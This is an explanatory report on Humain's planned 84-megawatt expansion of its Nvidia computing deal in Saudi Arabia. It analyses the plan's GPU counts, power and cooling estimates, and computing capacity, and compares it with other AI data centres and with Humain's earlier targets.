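# Humain's 84-megawatt expansion of its Nvidia deal in Saudi Arabia

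## What Humain and Nvidia announced

On 22 October 2026 Humain, an AI company founded and controlled by the Saudi state, said it would expand its partnership with the American chip designer Nvidia by up to 84 megawatts of AI computing capacity. Data-centre companies measure capacity by the electrical power their computers can draw. Humain estimates that the expansion amounts to about 27,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Installation would begin in the last quarter of 2026 and continue through 2027.

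Most of the detail comes from *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), an article in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) relayed its figures later that day. Humain would start with 14 megawatts of HGX B300 systems, an eight-GPU server platform from Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra generation, with about 6,000 GPUs in total. In 2027 it would add 70 megawatts of Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, with roughly 21,000 GPUs. An unnamed US customer would get 50 of those 70 megawatts, and Humain Cloud, the company's computing rental service, would get the other 20.

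| Part of the plan | Capacity | GPUs | Timetable | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGX B300 | 14 MW | about 6,000 | begins in the fourth quarter of 2026 | not stated |
| Vera Rubin | 50 MW | about 15,000 (calculated) | target of June 2027 | unnamed US customer |
| Vera Rubin | 20 MW | about 6,000 (calculated) | target of July or August 2027 | Humain Cloud |
| Total | up to 84 MW | about 27,000 | | |

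The National gave a single count of 21,000 GPUs for all 70 megawatts of Vera Rubin. The table's 15,000 and 6,000 are estimates made by dividing that count in proportion to the megawatts, which assumes that both projects use the same equipment. EconoTimes gives the 2027 dates as targets but does not specify whether they mark the delivery of the machines, the start of service or full operation.

### How firm the plan is

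Humain's own post gave less detail than The National's report. According to EconoTimes, the post gave the expansion's overall size, the two hardware generations and their rough timing, and the aim of widening access to advanced computing for enterprises, developers and "AI innovators". EconoTimes credits the size of each phase, the division between customers and the target months to The National. The National had a good source in Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, who spoke to it about the plan and promised Nvidia computing in Saudi Arabia "at meaningful scale". But Humain is less bound by these details than if it had published them itself.

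There is even less on record from Nvidia. EconoTimes quotes no Nvidia statement about the October plan. It cites an Nvidia product sheet showing that the HGX B300 is part of the Blackwell Ultra platform, and an Nvidia announcement from May 2025. A purchase order with quantities and delivery dates would be much stronger evidence than either document.

The National reported that both Vera Rubin projects were still subject to final agreements and deployment plans. Those projects account for 70 of the 84 megawatts (83 percent) and about 21,000 of the 27,000 GPUs. The 14 megawatts of HGX B300 look the most secure, since EconoTimes mentions no such condition for them and Humain already runs machines of that type. The deal is also for "up to" 84 megawatts, which sets a maximum but commits Humain to no minimum.

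Humain did not disclose the contract value, the customers' names, the financing terms or the exact commissioning dates. Without a price, outsiders cannot tell how large a commitment the company has made, and its promise to "begin" in the fourth quarter does not include a completion date. Amin's remark places the computers in Saudi Arabia, where Humain could build in several places, but EconoTimes does not name a site. It also does not mention the US export permission required to send Nvidia's advanced chips to the kingdom.

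Humain also did not say whether the 84 megawatts count towards its earlier Nvidia targets or add to them. NVIDIA announced the first target, up to 500 megawatts over five years, in May 2025. HUMAIN (2025) announced the second, up to 600,000 GPUs over three years, that November.

Another Humain deal became public on the same day and is easy to confuse with this one because both involve 50 megawatts. According to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026), the Dutch cloud company Nebius signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 megawatts at a campus Humain is building in Oxagon, the industrial district of the Neom development on the Red Sea. That campus has a planned capacity of 360 megawatts and should open in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027. The unnamed customer in The National's report, by contrast, is American and has a target of June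 2027.

### Humain

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain in May 2025. Aramco, the Saudi oil company, completed its purchase of a 49 percent stake shortly after the Nvidia announcement, as Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reported on 1 November. PIF keeps the other 51 percent.

Humain makes software and computers as well as building data centres. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) traces its growth from Allam, an Arabic-language AI model, to products including the chatbot Humain Chat, the Horizon line of computers, and Humain One. The company has also begun preparing for a possible public share sale but has not announced a date or size.

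The data centres are nevertheless the largest part of its ambitions. In 2025 Amin told the Financial Times that Humain aimed for 1.9 gigawatts (1,900 megawatts) of capacity by 2030 and 6.6 gigawatts by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM. By November 2026, Arab News gave the 2030 target as 3 gigawatts. The October expansion of 84 megawatts equals 4.4 percent of the earlier 2030 target and 2.8 percent of the later one.

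The expansion looks much larger when compared with Saudi Arabia's existing data-centre capacity. Fortune (2026) reported official Saudi figures of 68 megawatts in 2021 and 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026. The additional 84 megawatts equals 18 percent of the 2026 total and exceeds the 2021 total. The comparison is rough, since the official figures may be based on a different measure of power from Humain's.

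Humain gets chips from several companies, including Nvidia. Fortune (2025) listed a $10 billion deal with AMD, Nvidia's main rival, for 500 megawatts over five years, an agreement with Qualcomm for 200 megawatts starting in 2026, and a partnership with the chip start-up Groq. At the end of August 2026, TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that systems with AMD's MI355X GPUs were already running in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers there and abroad. If the Vera Rubin agreements are delayed, Humain will still have computing capacity to sell, though customers who have written their software for Nvidia's chips cannot always move it easily to other chips.

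### What Nvidia supplies

Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on a screen, which requires the same simple calculation for millions of points at once. AI models involve the same kind of work. A model consists largely of numbers, often many billions of them, and to produce an answer a computer multiplies its input by blocks of those numbers, layer after layer. Training repeats this process over enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch to reduce the model's errors. Most of the multiplications in a block do not depend on one another, so a GPU can spread them across thousands of simple arithmetic units and do many at once. An ordinary central processor, or CPU, has a modest number of more powerful cores, which suit varied tasks done in sequence.

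Large models do not fit in a single GPU's memory and would take far too long to train on one. Engineers therefore divide the work among many GPUs, which must constantly exchange partial results. The connections between GPUs can limit the system's speed as much as the GPUs themselves, so Nvidia sells its chips as parts of larger assemblies.

The HGX B300 joins eight GPUs on one platform, which computer manufacturers build into servers with a central processor, storage and networking. Vera Rubin comes mainly as the NVL72, a cabinet-sized rack that combines 72 Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's Vera central processors. James (2026), in *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*, described a Japanese project in which the company Noetra plans 382 such racks, with 27,500 Rubin GPUs and 13,750 Vera processors, or two GPUs per processor. Humain's 27,000 is also a count of GPUs, so the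 number of separate machines will be far smaller.

### How customers rent computing

Most organisations that use AI rent the hardware from a cloud provider, a company that buys, houses and powers the machines and sells access to them over a network. A customer uploads software and data, runs a job on the provider's GPUs and pays for the time, by the hour or under a longer reservation. This spares the customer a large purchase and the work of running a data centre. The provider's risk is that machines sit idle, because GPUs lose value as newer ones appear, whether or not anyone is using them.

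NVIDIA promotes a group of such providers that build on its systems as "AI Clouds", and says their users include start-ups, businesses and whole nations. Humain Cloud follows this model and emphasizes local hosting, which lets Saudi organizations keep their data and computing inside the kingdom. Humain launched the service on HGX B300 systems at LEAP, a Saudi technology conference, around the start of September 2026. Ismail (2026) named the Saudi Ministry of Commerce as an early customer. The ministry uses the cloud for regulatory inspections, fraud detection and business registration.

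At its launch Humain Cloud had 1.1 megawatts in operation, which Middle East AI News called "a small operational slice of a far larger commitment" between Humain and Nvidia. The 20 megawatts of Vera Rubin in the October plan would be about 18 times as much. Humain had already set a goal of roughly 35 megawatts for the service by mid-2027, according to MENA Startup Digest's *HUMAIN Launches NVIDIA Blackwell AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia*. The October figures closely match that goal, with 1.1 megawatts in operation, 14 of HGX B300 and 20 of Vera Rubin adding up to 35.1.

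The sum suggests that 34 of the 84 megawatts belong to an expansion Humain had made public weeks earlier. This assumes that the new HGX B300 systems are for Humain Cloud. That is likely, since the cloud already runs on the same hardware, but EconoTimes doesn't say who will use them.

The US customer's 50 megawatts would be a different sort of business from a cloud like Humain's, which divides its machines among many tenants who come and go. A customer that wants tens of megawatts usually commits to a whole block of capacity before or during construction, in a contract called an offtake agreement. The owner can show lenders the agreement as evidence of future income, and the customer secures computing that might otherwise go to a competitor. Nebius' preliminary agreement at Neom suggests this kind of arrangement. Because Nebius is itself a cloud company, it would presumably rent the computing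 out to its own customers. EconoTimes does not describe the form of the US customer's contract, and Humain has no assured income from this prospective tenant until the parties sign one.

### Why the plan is in megawatts

Electrical power is a steadier measure of a data centre's size than the number of chips, because each generation of GPU differs from the last in speed and power use. The grid connection, transformers and cooling plant limit how much power the computers in a building can draw, and that limit usually outlasts several generations of chips. Engineers can also use the power figure to work out how much cooling they must provide, since nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. Many builders also plan in megawatts because a large grid connection takes them longer to obtain than the computers do.

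A megawatt measures the rate at which equipment uses energy. Computers drawing 84 megawatts continuously would use 2,016 megawatt-hours of energy in a day (84 megawatts × 24 hours), though they draw less when some machines are idle.

The figure can also refer to either a site's IT load or its total power demand. The IT load is the power that the computers draw, including their storage and network equipment. Total demand is always larger because it also includes the electricity that runs pumps, fans and chillers, and the power lost in conversion on its way to the machines. Carefully written documents specify which measure they use. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), for instance, describes a November loan to Humain that covers GPUs for roughly 25 megawatts "of IT load".

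EconoTimes describes the October expansion as 84 megawatts of "AI computing capacity". The phrase most naturally means IT load, but it is not precise enough to be sure. The distinction may matter when comparing Humain's plan with the Noetra project, which has almost the same number of GPUs but which James put at 140 megawatts. Humain's mix of hardware explains part of the gap because, on The National's figures, its 6,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs each use less power than the Rubin GPUs. The rest may be because Noetra's total includes cooling and Humain's does not.

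## How 84 megawatts becomes 27,000 chips

The HGX B300 phase has 2.3 kilowatts of power per GPU (14 megawatts ÷ 6,000), and the Vera Rubin phase has 3.3 kilowatts (70 megawatts ÷ 21,000). Both figures cover much more than the GPU itself. In a June 2026 datasheet, NVIDIA assumes 1.8 kilowatts for a Rubin GPU in one of its smaller systems, a little over half of Humain's 3.3.

The rest goes to equipment that the GPU needs to work. Each server also contains central processors, which prepare data and hand out tasks, along with their memory, storage and network cards. Outside the servers, switches link them into a cluster, and other computers store data and manage jobs. Some energy also turns to heat at each step as the building lowers the grid's high voltage towards the very low voltage a chip uses.

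Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, has estimated the size of these layers, mostly from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200, an earlier Blackwell product. At peak, a server uses 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs alone. All the computing equipment in the building uses 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the whole building, with cooling and electrical losses, uses 1.4 times as much as the computing equipment. These factors multiply to 2.44, so GPUs get only about 41 percent of a typical AI data centre's power. Humain hasn't said whether its megawatts include cooling and electrical losses, but we can test this against the published ratings of the two machines.

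### The two machines

The first phase's 6,000 GPUs would fill about 750 servers. Power use varies a little between manufacturers' servers. Nvidia's own version, the DGX B300, draws 14.5 kilowatts and at most 15, according to Nvidia's user guide. Supermicro, an American server maker, allows 60 kilowatts for a rack of four HGX B300 servers, or 15 kilowatts each. The two central processors in each Supermicro server account for only 0.7 of those 15 kilowatts.

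The second phase's 21,000 GPUs would fill about 292 Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, assuming Humain buys only these racks. A fast internal network, NVLink, connects the 72 GPUs in each rack so that software can use them almost as one large processor. The phase's 70 megawatts would allow about 240 kilowatts per rack. Nvidia's planning documents rate the rack at 227 kilowatts when its GPUs run at their highest power setting, called MaxP. Nvidia also sells Rubin GPUs on eight-GPU boards, and the 21,000 GPUs would fill 2,625 servers of that kind.

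Engineers measure a GPU's speed by how many floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) it performs per second. One petaflop is 10¹⁵ of these per second. A chip works faster when it stores each number in fewer bits, but the numbers are less exact. The FP8 format uses 8 bits and FP4 uses 4. Nvidia often advertises "sparse" speeds, which a chip can reach only if the software lets it skip many multiplications. The table gives the lower "dense" speeds, which apply to most work. The B300 figures come from a datasheet by NVIDIA (2025) and the user guide, and the Rubin figures come from NVIDIA's current product page and the planning documents. The per-GPU figures are calculated where Nvidia gives only a total for the machine.

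| | HGX B300 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Rubin ÷ B300, per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs per machine | 8 | 72 | |
| Rated power of the machine | about 15 kW | 227 kW | |
| Rated power per GPU | 1.9 kW | 3.2 kW | 1.7 |
| Memory per GPU | 288 GB | 288 GB | 1.0 |
| Memory speed per GPU | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 2.4 |
| FP8 speed per GPU, dense | 4.5 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops | 3.9 |
| FP4 speed per GPU, dense | 13.5 petaflops | 35 petaflops | 2.6 |
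| Cooling | air or liquid | liquid | |

A Rubin GPU is therefore between 2.4 and 3.9 times as fast as a B300, depending on the task, and uses about 1.7 times the power. Some of the Rubin figures may still change. In its June datasheet, Nvidia listed a memory speed of 22 terabytes per second and called its numbers preliminary. The product page now lists 19.2.

### Why Vera Rubin needs liquid cooling

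Air can still cool an HGX B300 server. Nvidia's user guide for the DGX B300 specifies 1,500 cubic feet (about 42 cubic metres) of air a minute, entering at 10 to 30 °C. Some buyers choose liquid anyway, and Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) includes a liquid-cooled HGX B300 server.

A Vera Rubin rack produces almost four times as much heat as Supermicro's rack of four B300 servers. With the same airflow per kilowatt as the DGX B300, the Vera Rubin rack would need about 11 cubic metres of air a second. Forcing that much air through the front of a standard cabinet would create a wind of roughly 30 kilometres an hour. Water holds thousands of times more heat than the same volume of air, so five to six litres of water a second, warming by 10 °C, would remove all 227 kilowatts.

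In the Vera Rubin rack, liquid runs through metal plates that sit against the chips, then through a heat exchanger that passes its heat to a second loop of pipes leading out of the building. The liquid can enter the rack as warm as 45 °C. NVIDIA chose this temperature because outside air can often cool water that warm without chillers, the refrigeration machines that use much of a data centre's cooling power. Chillers are still needed in very hot weather, which matters for any site in Saudi Arabia.

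### Whether the 84 megawatts include cooling

Data-centre operators measure a building's overhead by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is its total power divided by its IT load. At a PUE of 1.25, the building uses another 25 watts for every 100 that reach the computers. Operators usually quote an annual average. Epoch AI's *Methodology* also uses a "peak PUE", which is the building's maximum total power divided by its maximum IT load. This tends to be slightly higher than the average because cooling uses the most power on the hottest days.

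NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* puts the PUE at around 1.25 for Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Vera Rubin. NVIDIA sells these systems, so it has reason to pick favourable conditions, and 1.1 is close to the best that any large operator achieves. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while an Uptime Institute industry survey found an average of 1.44 among data centres of 30 megawatts or more. Specialised AI facilities in the United States averaged 1.14 in 2023, according to a US report on data-centre energy use cited in Epoch AI's *Estimation*.

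The next table uses these numbers to estimate how much power Humain's plan should need, with and without cooling. It starts with the machines' maximum ratings (15 kilowatts per B300 server and 227 per Vera Rubin rack), adds Epoch AI's 14 percent for switches and other computing equipment, and then applies Nvidia's two PUE figures.

| Calculated power, in megawatts | HGX B300 | Vera Rubin | Both |
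|---|---|---|---|
| GPU servers and racks only | 11 | 66 | 77 |
| All computing equipment (IT load) | 13 | 75 | 88 |
| Whole building, with cooling | 16 | 83 | 99 |
| Humain's figure | 14 | 70 | 84 |

Humain's 84 megawatts is 5 percent below the estimated IT load and 15 percent below the estimated load for the whole building. If the building were less efficient, with the peak PUE of 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes for most operators, the whole-building estimate would rise to about 124 megawatts.

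Two other Vera Rubin projects also suggest that Humain's 21,000 Rubin GPUs would take more than 70 megawatts. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a unit of 1,152 GPUs in a "5MW power envelope", or 4.3 kilowatts per GPU. James reported 140 megawatts and 27,500 GPUs for Japan's Noetra project, or 5.1 kilowatts per GPU. That very likely includes cooling, because Epoch AI's factors give nearly the same figure for a whole building (3.15 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 5.0 kilowatts). At these two rates, Humain's GPUs would take 91 or 107 megawatts.

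The Vera Rubin phase looks tight even if its 70 megawatts only has to cover IT load, because that would leave only 4 megawatts for everything outside the GPU racks. That may be enough if Humain keeps supporting equipment to a minimum, and Epoch AI's 14 percent comes from an older design whose GPUs draw less power. But NVIDIA's own full-scale layout for 1,152 Rubin GPUs uses 40 racks, and only 16 of them hold the GPUs. The other 24 handle tasks such as storage, networking and general processing.

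Humain could also be planning to run the GPUs below full power. Nvidia offers a lower setting called MaxQ, at which a chip does the most work per watt. Spheron, a cloud company, cites an estimate by the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo of about 190 kilowatts per rack at MaxQ and 230 at the higher setting, MaxP. Nvidia's rating of 227 is close to Kuo's MaxP figure, which lends some credibility to his MaxQ figure too. At 190 kilowatts per rack, the 21,000 GPUs would need just under 70 megawatts including cooling, at a PUE of 1.1, which is almost exactly Humain's figure.

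The first phase is harder to explain if its 14 megawatts cover the whole building. With the B300 servers at full power, that would imply a PUE of about 1.09, much better than the 1.25 Nvidia gives for Blackwell. The plan's 84 megawatts more likely refer to IT load, though Humain would have to publish its definition to settle the matter. If they do, the sites will need about 95 megawatts of supply at Nvidia's PUE figures, or 118 at a PUE of 1.4.

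These are all maximum ratings, and actual use will be lower. Epoch AI says large AI data centres typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance, which for 84 megawatts would be 50 to 67. Nvidia sells a system called MaxLPS that moves unused power from one rack to another every few seconds, so an operator can install more racks than the supply could run at full power at once. For Vera Rubin, Nvidia projects up to 40 percent more GPUs within the same site power, though it is still testing this and the figure applies mainly to serving models, which leaves more power unused than training does. On that projection, a supply sized for 21,000 Rubin GPUs at full power could support up to 29,400 if the site also had enough rack space, cooling and network capacity.

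### Comparing chips of different generations

The total of 27,000 GPUs combines two very different chips, and Nvidia has also changed what it counts as one GPU. It originally called its new rack the Vera Rubin NVL144 and then renamed it the NVL72, according to an editor's note from the company. Each Rubin GPU is a package containing two large pieces of silicon. The number in the rack's name used to refer to the pieces and now refers to the packages, so it fell from 144 to 72 for the same hardware.

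Humain's 21,000 chips must be packages. If they were individual pieces of silicon, they would fill only about 146 racks, and 70 megawatts would allow 480 kilowatts for each rack, over twice its rating. Epoch AI warns of a similar confusion with the GB200, a "superchip" that contains two GPUs. It has found that industry sources who mention 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs, or 25,000 superchips.

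Epoch AI compares different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia GPU from 2022 that became the standard chip for training large models. To convert a group of chips, Epoch AI divides their combined FP8 speed by the H100's dense FP8 speed of 1.979 petaflops. It chose FP8 because, as far as its researchers know, developers use that format for most of the largest training runs.

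By this measure, a B300 in an HGX server equals 2.3 H100s and a Rubin GPU equals 8.8. The first phase comes to about 14,000 H100-equivalents (6,000 × 4.5 ÷ 1.979) and the second to about 186,000 (21,000 × 17.5 ÷ 1.979), for a total of 200,000. Epoch AI's records for other sites imply 2.5 for the B300, probably because those sites use the faster version in Nvidia's GB300 racks. Using 2.5 would add only about 1,500 H100-equivalents to Humain's total.

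The first phase therefore has 22 percent of the plan's GPUs but 7 percent of its computing power. The other 93 percent depends on the Vera Rubin projects, which still need final agreements. The unnamed US customer's share would be about 133,000 H100-equivalents, two-thirds of the plan's total.

Rubin's advantage over older chips is smaller on 16-bit numbers, which developers still use where they need more precision, than in FP8. At 16 bits, a Rubin GPU reaches 4 petaflops, about four times the speed of an H100 and less than twice that of a B300. Humain's whole plan would then equal just under 100,000 H100s, half as many as in FP8.

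### Training and serving models

GPUs training one large model have to exchange results constantly, so the size of the largest connected group matters more than the total number. In Humain's plan, that group is probably the US customer's block of around 15,000 Rubin GPUs, if Humain installs them all in one place.

At its peak, such a block would perform 2.6 × 10²⁰ FP8 operations per second. GPUs spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. If a training run achieved 35 percent of the peak, a month of work would provide 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word). The block could therefore train a model with 400 billion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in a month (6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁴ = 2.4 × 10²⁶).

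The model could be several times larger than 400 billion parameters if it used a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters process each token. In the main training claim on its datasheet, Nvidia projects that Vera Rubin could train a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion total parameters on 100 trillion tokens in a month, using a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 racks would need.

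In mid-2024 the customer's block would have been larger than any data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the largest at that time at 100,000 H100-equivalents. It also projects that, if training runs kept growing at the same rate, the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million. The customer's block would be about a twentieth of that. It could train a very capable model or support a great deal of research, but a developer competing at the frontier would also need other sites.

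Serving a finished model to users is easier to divide, because each copy of the model can run on its own small group of GPUs. Memory is often the main constraint. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte in an 8-bit format, so it would fit in a single HGX B300 server, which has 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory. Humain's first phase could in principle run 750 copies at once. An NVL72 rack has 20.7 terabytes, enough for a much larger model or for many users with long conversations, which the system also has to keep in memory.

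Memory speed matters too, because the GPU repeatedly reads the parameters it needs from memory as it writes an answer. A Rubin GPU reads memory 2.4 times as fast as a B300. In a test by the cloud company CoreWeave, which NVIDIA published in July 2026, a Vera Rubin rack running the model DeepSeek-R1 produced ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt as a Grace Blackwell rack.

Humain's customers shouldn't expect a tenfold gain on every job. The test covered one model, and both companies profit from selling Vera Rubin. Between Humain's two phases, FP8 speed per megawatt rises only 2.7-fold. The rest of CoreWeave's gain probably comes from faster memory, better links between GPUs, and 4-bit arithmetic, which help some models much more than others.

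### How it compares with the largest data centres

Stargate Abilene, a Texas data centre that serves OpenAI, is one of the biggest in operation. Epoch AI lists it at 824 megawatts of IT power and 1.02 million H100-equivalents. If Humain's megawatts are also IT load, its expansion would have 10 percent of Abilene's power and about 20 percent of its computing. The shares differ because Abilene uses Blackwell chips, which do less FP8 work per watt than Humain's Rubin chips. In 16-bit arithmetic, Humain's share of the computing would also be about 10 percent.

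Abilene is also growing in steps larger than Humain's whole expansion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records an increase of 206 megawatts and 255,000 H100-equivalents there on 1 November 2026. Two sites draw more power than Abilene: Amazon's New Carlisle in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 946. Colossus 2 has the most computing, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents.

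Meta's data centre in Aiken is closer to Humain's scale. In early November it had 129 megawatts of power and 58,300 B300 chips, with computing capacity equivalent to 147,000 H100s. Humain would have fewer than half as many chips and about two-thirds of the power, but roughly a third more computing capacity in FP8. Aiken is already running, while most of Humain's chips would not arrive until 2027. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre only if they are close together, generally within 10 kilometres. If Humain spreads its 84 megawatts over several cities, each site would rank well below Aiken in power.

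## How much of the plan is new

Humain had announced plans for Nvidia computing three times before October 2026. Only the US customer's 50 megawatts appear to go beyond those plans.

### The earlier agreements

On 13 May 2025, as PIF launched Humain, NVIDIA (2025) announced that the new company would build AI data centres in Saudi Arabia with a projected capacity of up to 500 megawatts. Humain would install "several hundred thousand" Nvidia GPUs in them over five years, starting with a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300s, which combine Blackwell Ultra GPUs with Nvidia's own central processors. Nvidia gave no date, site or price for the supercomputer.

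Humain could run "several hundred thousand" GPUs on 500 megawatts only if they used less power than the ones it now plans to install. It now allows 2.3 kilowatts for each B300, so 500 megawatts would run about 214,000 of them. At the 3.3 kilowatts it allows for each Rubin GPU, the same power would run only 150,000.

On 19 November, six months after the May agreement, HUMAIN (2025) announced a larger plan with a shorter timeline. The company plans to deploy up to 600,000 of Nvidia's "latest AI infrastructure technologies" in Saudi Arabia and the United States over three years. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* treated this as a revision of the May plan and took the 600,000 to be GPUs. Humain's wording could also cover central processors and network equipment, which are among Nvidia's infrastructure products. If all 600,000 are GPUs and each needs 3.1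 kilowatts, the average in the October plan, they would need nearly 1,900 megawatts, almost four times the capacity in the May agreement.

The third plan came with the launch of Humain Cloud, around the start of September 2026. It was far smaller, but 1.1 megawatts were already in operation. At 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, that is about 470 GPUs, or 59 servers. Ismail said the service's goal was 35.1 megawatts by 2027.

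### The match with the cloud's goal

The October plan would take Humain Cloud exactly to that goal (1.1 + 14 + 20 = 35.1) if the new HGX B300 systems are for the cloud.

The match to a tenth of a megawatt adds little evidence, because the tenth comes from the 1.1 megawatts included on both sides of the sum. Still, two unrelated plans would rarely produce the same whole number, and the timing is also similar. Middle East AI News reported a mid-2027 date for the cloud's goal, close to the July or August target that The National reported for the Vera Rubin machines.

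Humain does not appear to have confirmed or denied this inference. If the 14 megawatts of HGX B300 are for someone else, the cloud would reach only 21.1 megawatts and would need another 14 to meet its goal. If the whole 34 megawatts come on top of the earlier goal, the cloud should reach 69.1 megawatts in 2027. An updated goal for the cloud would show which interpretation is right.

Even if the inference is correct, most of the plan is new, because the US customer's 50 megawatts make up 60 percent of the power.

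However, Humain may have already announced the project behind those 50 megawatts. In November 2025, Elon Musk said the first phase of a planned Saudi data centre for his company xAI would be 50 megawatts, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). Another candidate is Together AI, a cloud company in San Francisco. *HUMAIN, Together AI to build new 250 MW data center in Kingdom* (Gad, 2026) reported on its partnership with Humain at the end of August. The October customer could be either company or neither. xAI planned to use GB300s in its first Saudi cluster, which makes it less likely to be the customer, though a project that has not yet bought its chips can switch to newer ones.

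### Progress towards the earlier targets

The table compares the October plan with the two 2025 targets. The percentages are calculated from the published figures, on the assumption that the 600,000 are all GPUs.

| Earlier target | Whole October plan | US customer's part only |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 MW over five years | 17% | 10% |
| Up to 600,000 GPUs over three years | 4.5% | 2.5% |

The first row shows much more progress than the second, mainly because the November target was much larger. Counting chips also understates the October plan, since most of its GPUs are from a newer, faster generation. If Humain had meant 600,000 GB300s, they would equal about 1.5 million H100s, using Epoch AI's factor of 2.5 H100s per GB300. The October plan's 200,000 H100-equivalents would be 13 percent of that.

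If Humain installed all 84 megawatts by August 2027, it would have about 85, including the 1.1 megawatts from the cloud's launch. It would then need to add roughly 150 megawatts a year to reach 500 by May 2030. That is ambitious, but several American sites are already growing faster.

To reach 600,000 GPUs by November 2028, Humain would need to add about 38,000 a month from August 2027, more each month than in the entire October plan. Chips that other companies install through Humain could make up some of the difference. For example, Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025) listed up to 150,000 GPUs for Amazon's cloud division. But these are also plans, and the target looks out of reach even with them.

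### What has arrived

Before an announced computer can run, Humain has to get US permission to import the chips, order them, take delivery and install them. The 18,000-GPU supercomputer is the best measure of Humain's progress, because the company planned to build it first.

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, described the machine in May 2025 as an "18,000 unit order" and expected deployment to begin in 2026. Calling it an order was probably premature. Bloomberg Law's *Saudi's Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025) reported that in August 2025 Amin said Humain was still in the process of buying chips from American companies. According to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025), Saudi regulators had by then given Humain permission to buy 18,000 Nvidia chips, but it still needed US government approval. That approval came in November, when the Commerce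 Department allowed the export of tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Fortune reported.

Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* reported in November that xAI's first cluster in the kingdom would have approximately 18,000 GB300s, the same number of chips as the machine Humain had announced in May. Humain may have found a customer for that machine. The companies have not said so, but it would be a mistake to count 36,000 chips without evidence of two separate orders.

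Amin announced the first shipment of Nvidia chips on 29 December 2025. He did not give the quantity or model, but he wanted everything running before the new year, three days away. A full set of 18,000 GB300s would fill 250 racks, far more than a team could install and test in that time, so this shipment was probably much smaller. Ismail (2025), in *HUMAIN receives first shipment of NVIDIA AI GPUs*, reported that Amin described it as building on Humain's earlier deployment of AI chips from Groq.

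Eight months later, at the cloud's launch, Humain reported only 1.1 megawatts of Nvidia capacity. Those systems were HGX B300 servers rather than the GB300s Nvidia had described, so they were not a first instalment of the supercomputer. No public report shows that Humain has installed the 18,000-GPU machine, which would use roughly 40 times as much power as the cloud did at launch. Humain publicised the smaller system at a major technology conference, so it would have little reason to keep quiet about the larger one. It may still be building the machine or may have replaced it with a later plan.

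Part of the delay may come from constructing the data centres. In August 2025, Humain expected to open sites in Riyadh and Dammam between April and June 2026, and planned to start each with as much as 100 megawatts. Both were still under construction in March, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Humain Secures 211 Land Plots in Saudi Arabia for Gigawatt-Scale AI Expansion* (2026).

The table shows the public record of Nvidia chips for Humain up to early December 2026.

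| Stage | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| Announced | up to 500 MW in May 2025, up to 600,000 units in November 2025, and up to 84 MW in October 2026 |
| Approved for export | tens of thousands of GPUs for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in November 2025 |
| Ordered | 18,000 GB300s, according to SemiAnalysis, though Humain was still buying chips three months later |
| Shipped | a first delivery of unstated size in December 2025 |
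| Running | 1.1 MW around the start of September 2026, or about 470 GPUs (calculated) |

This is a minimum, because Humain does not publish a running count of its chips and could have received more than it has announced. It doesn't appear to have reported installing any of the October machines yet, although the first 14 megawatts should begin this quarter. The November loan that Nexithon Technologies described helps Humain pay for about 25 megawatts of GPUs, but it is not evidence that any have arrived.

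The American half of the November 2025 plan is no clearer. In December 2025, Global AI, Humain's partner for data centres in the United States, announced that its first GB300 racks had arrived in New York (Global AI, 2025). Global AI presented the delivery as its own, so the delivery is not good evidence that Humain has any Nvidia chips there.

### AMD, Cisco and Qualcomm

Humain has probably made more progress with AMD's chips than with Nvidia's. Its AMD MI355X systems were serving customers by the end of August 2026 and use a Cisco network, according to AMD (2026). Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, called the installation her company's largest cluster outside the United States for inference (running trained models). Amin said Humain would deploy 13,000 AMD GPUs during 2026, according to Middle East AI News.

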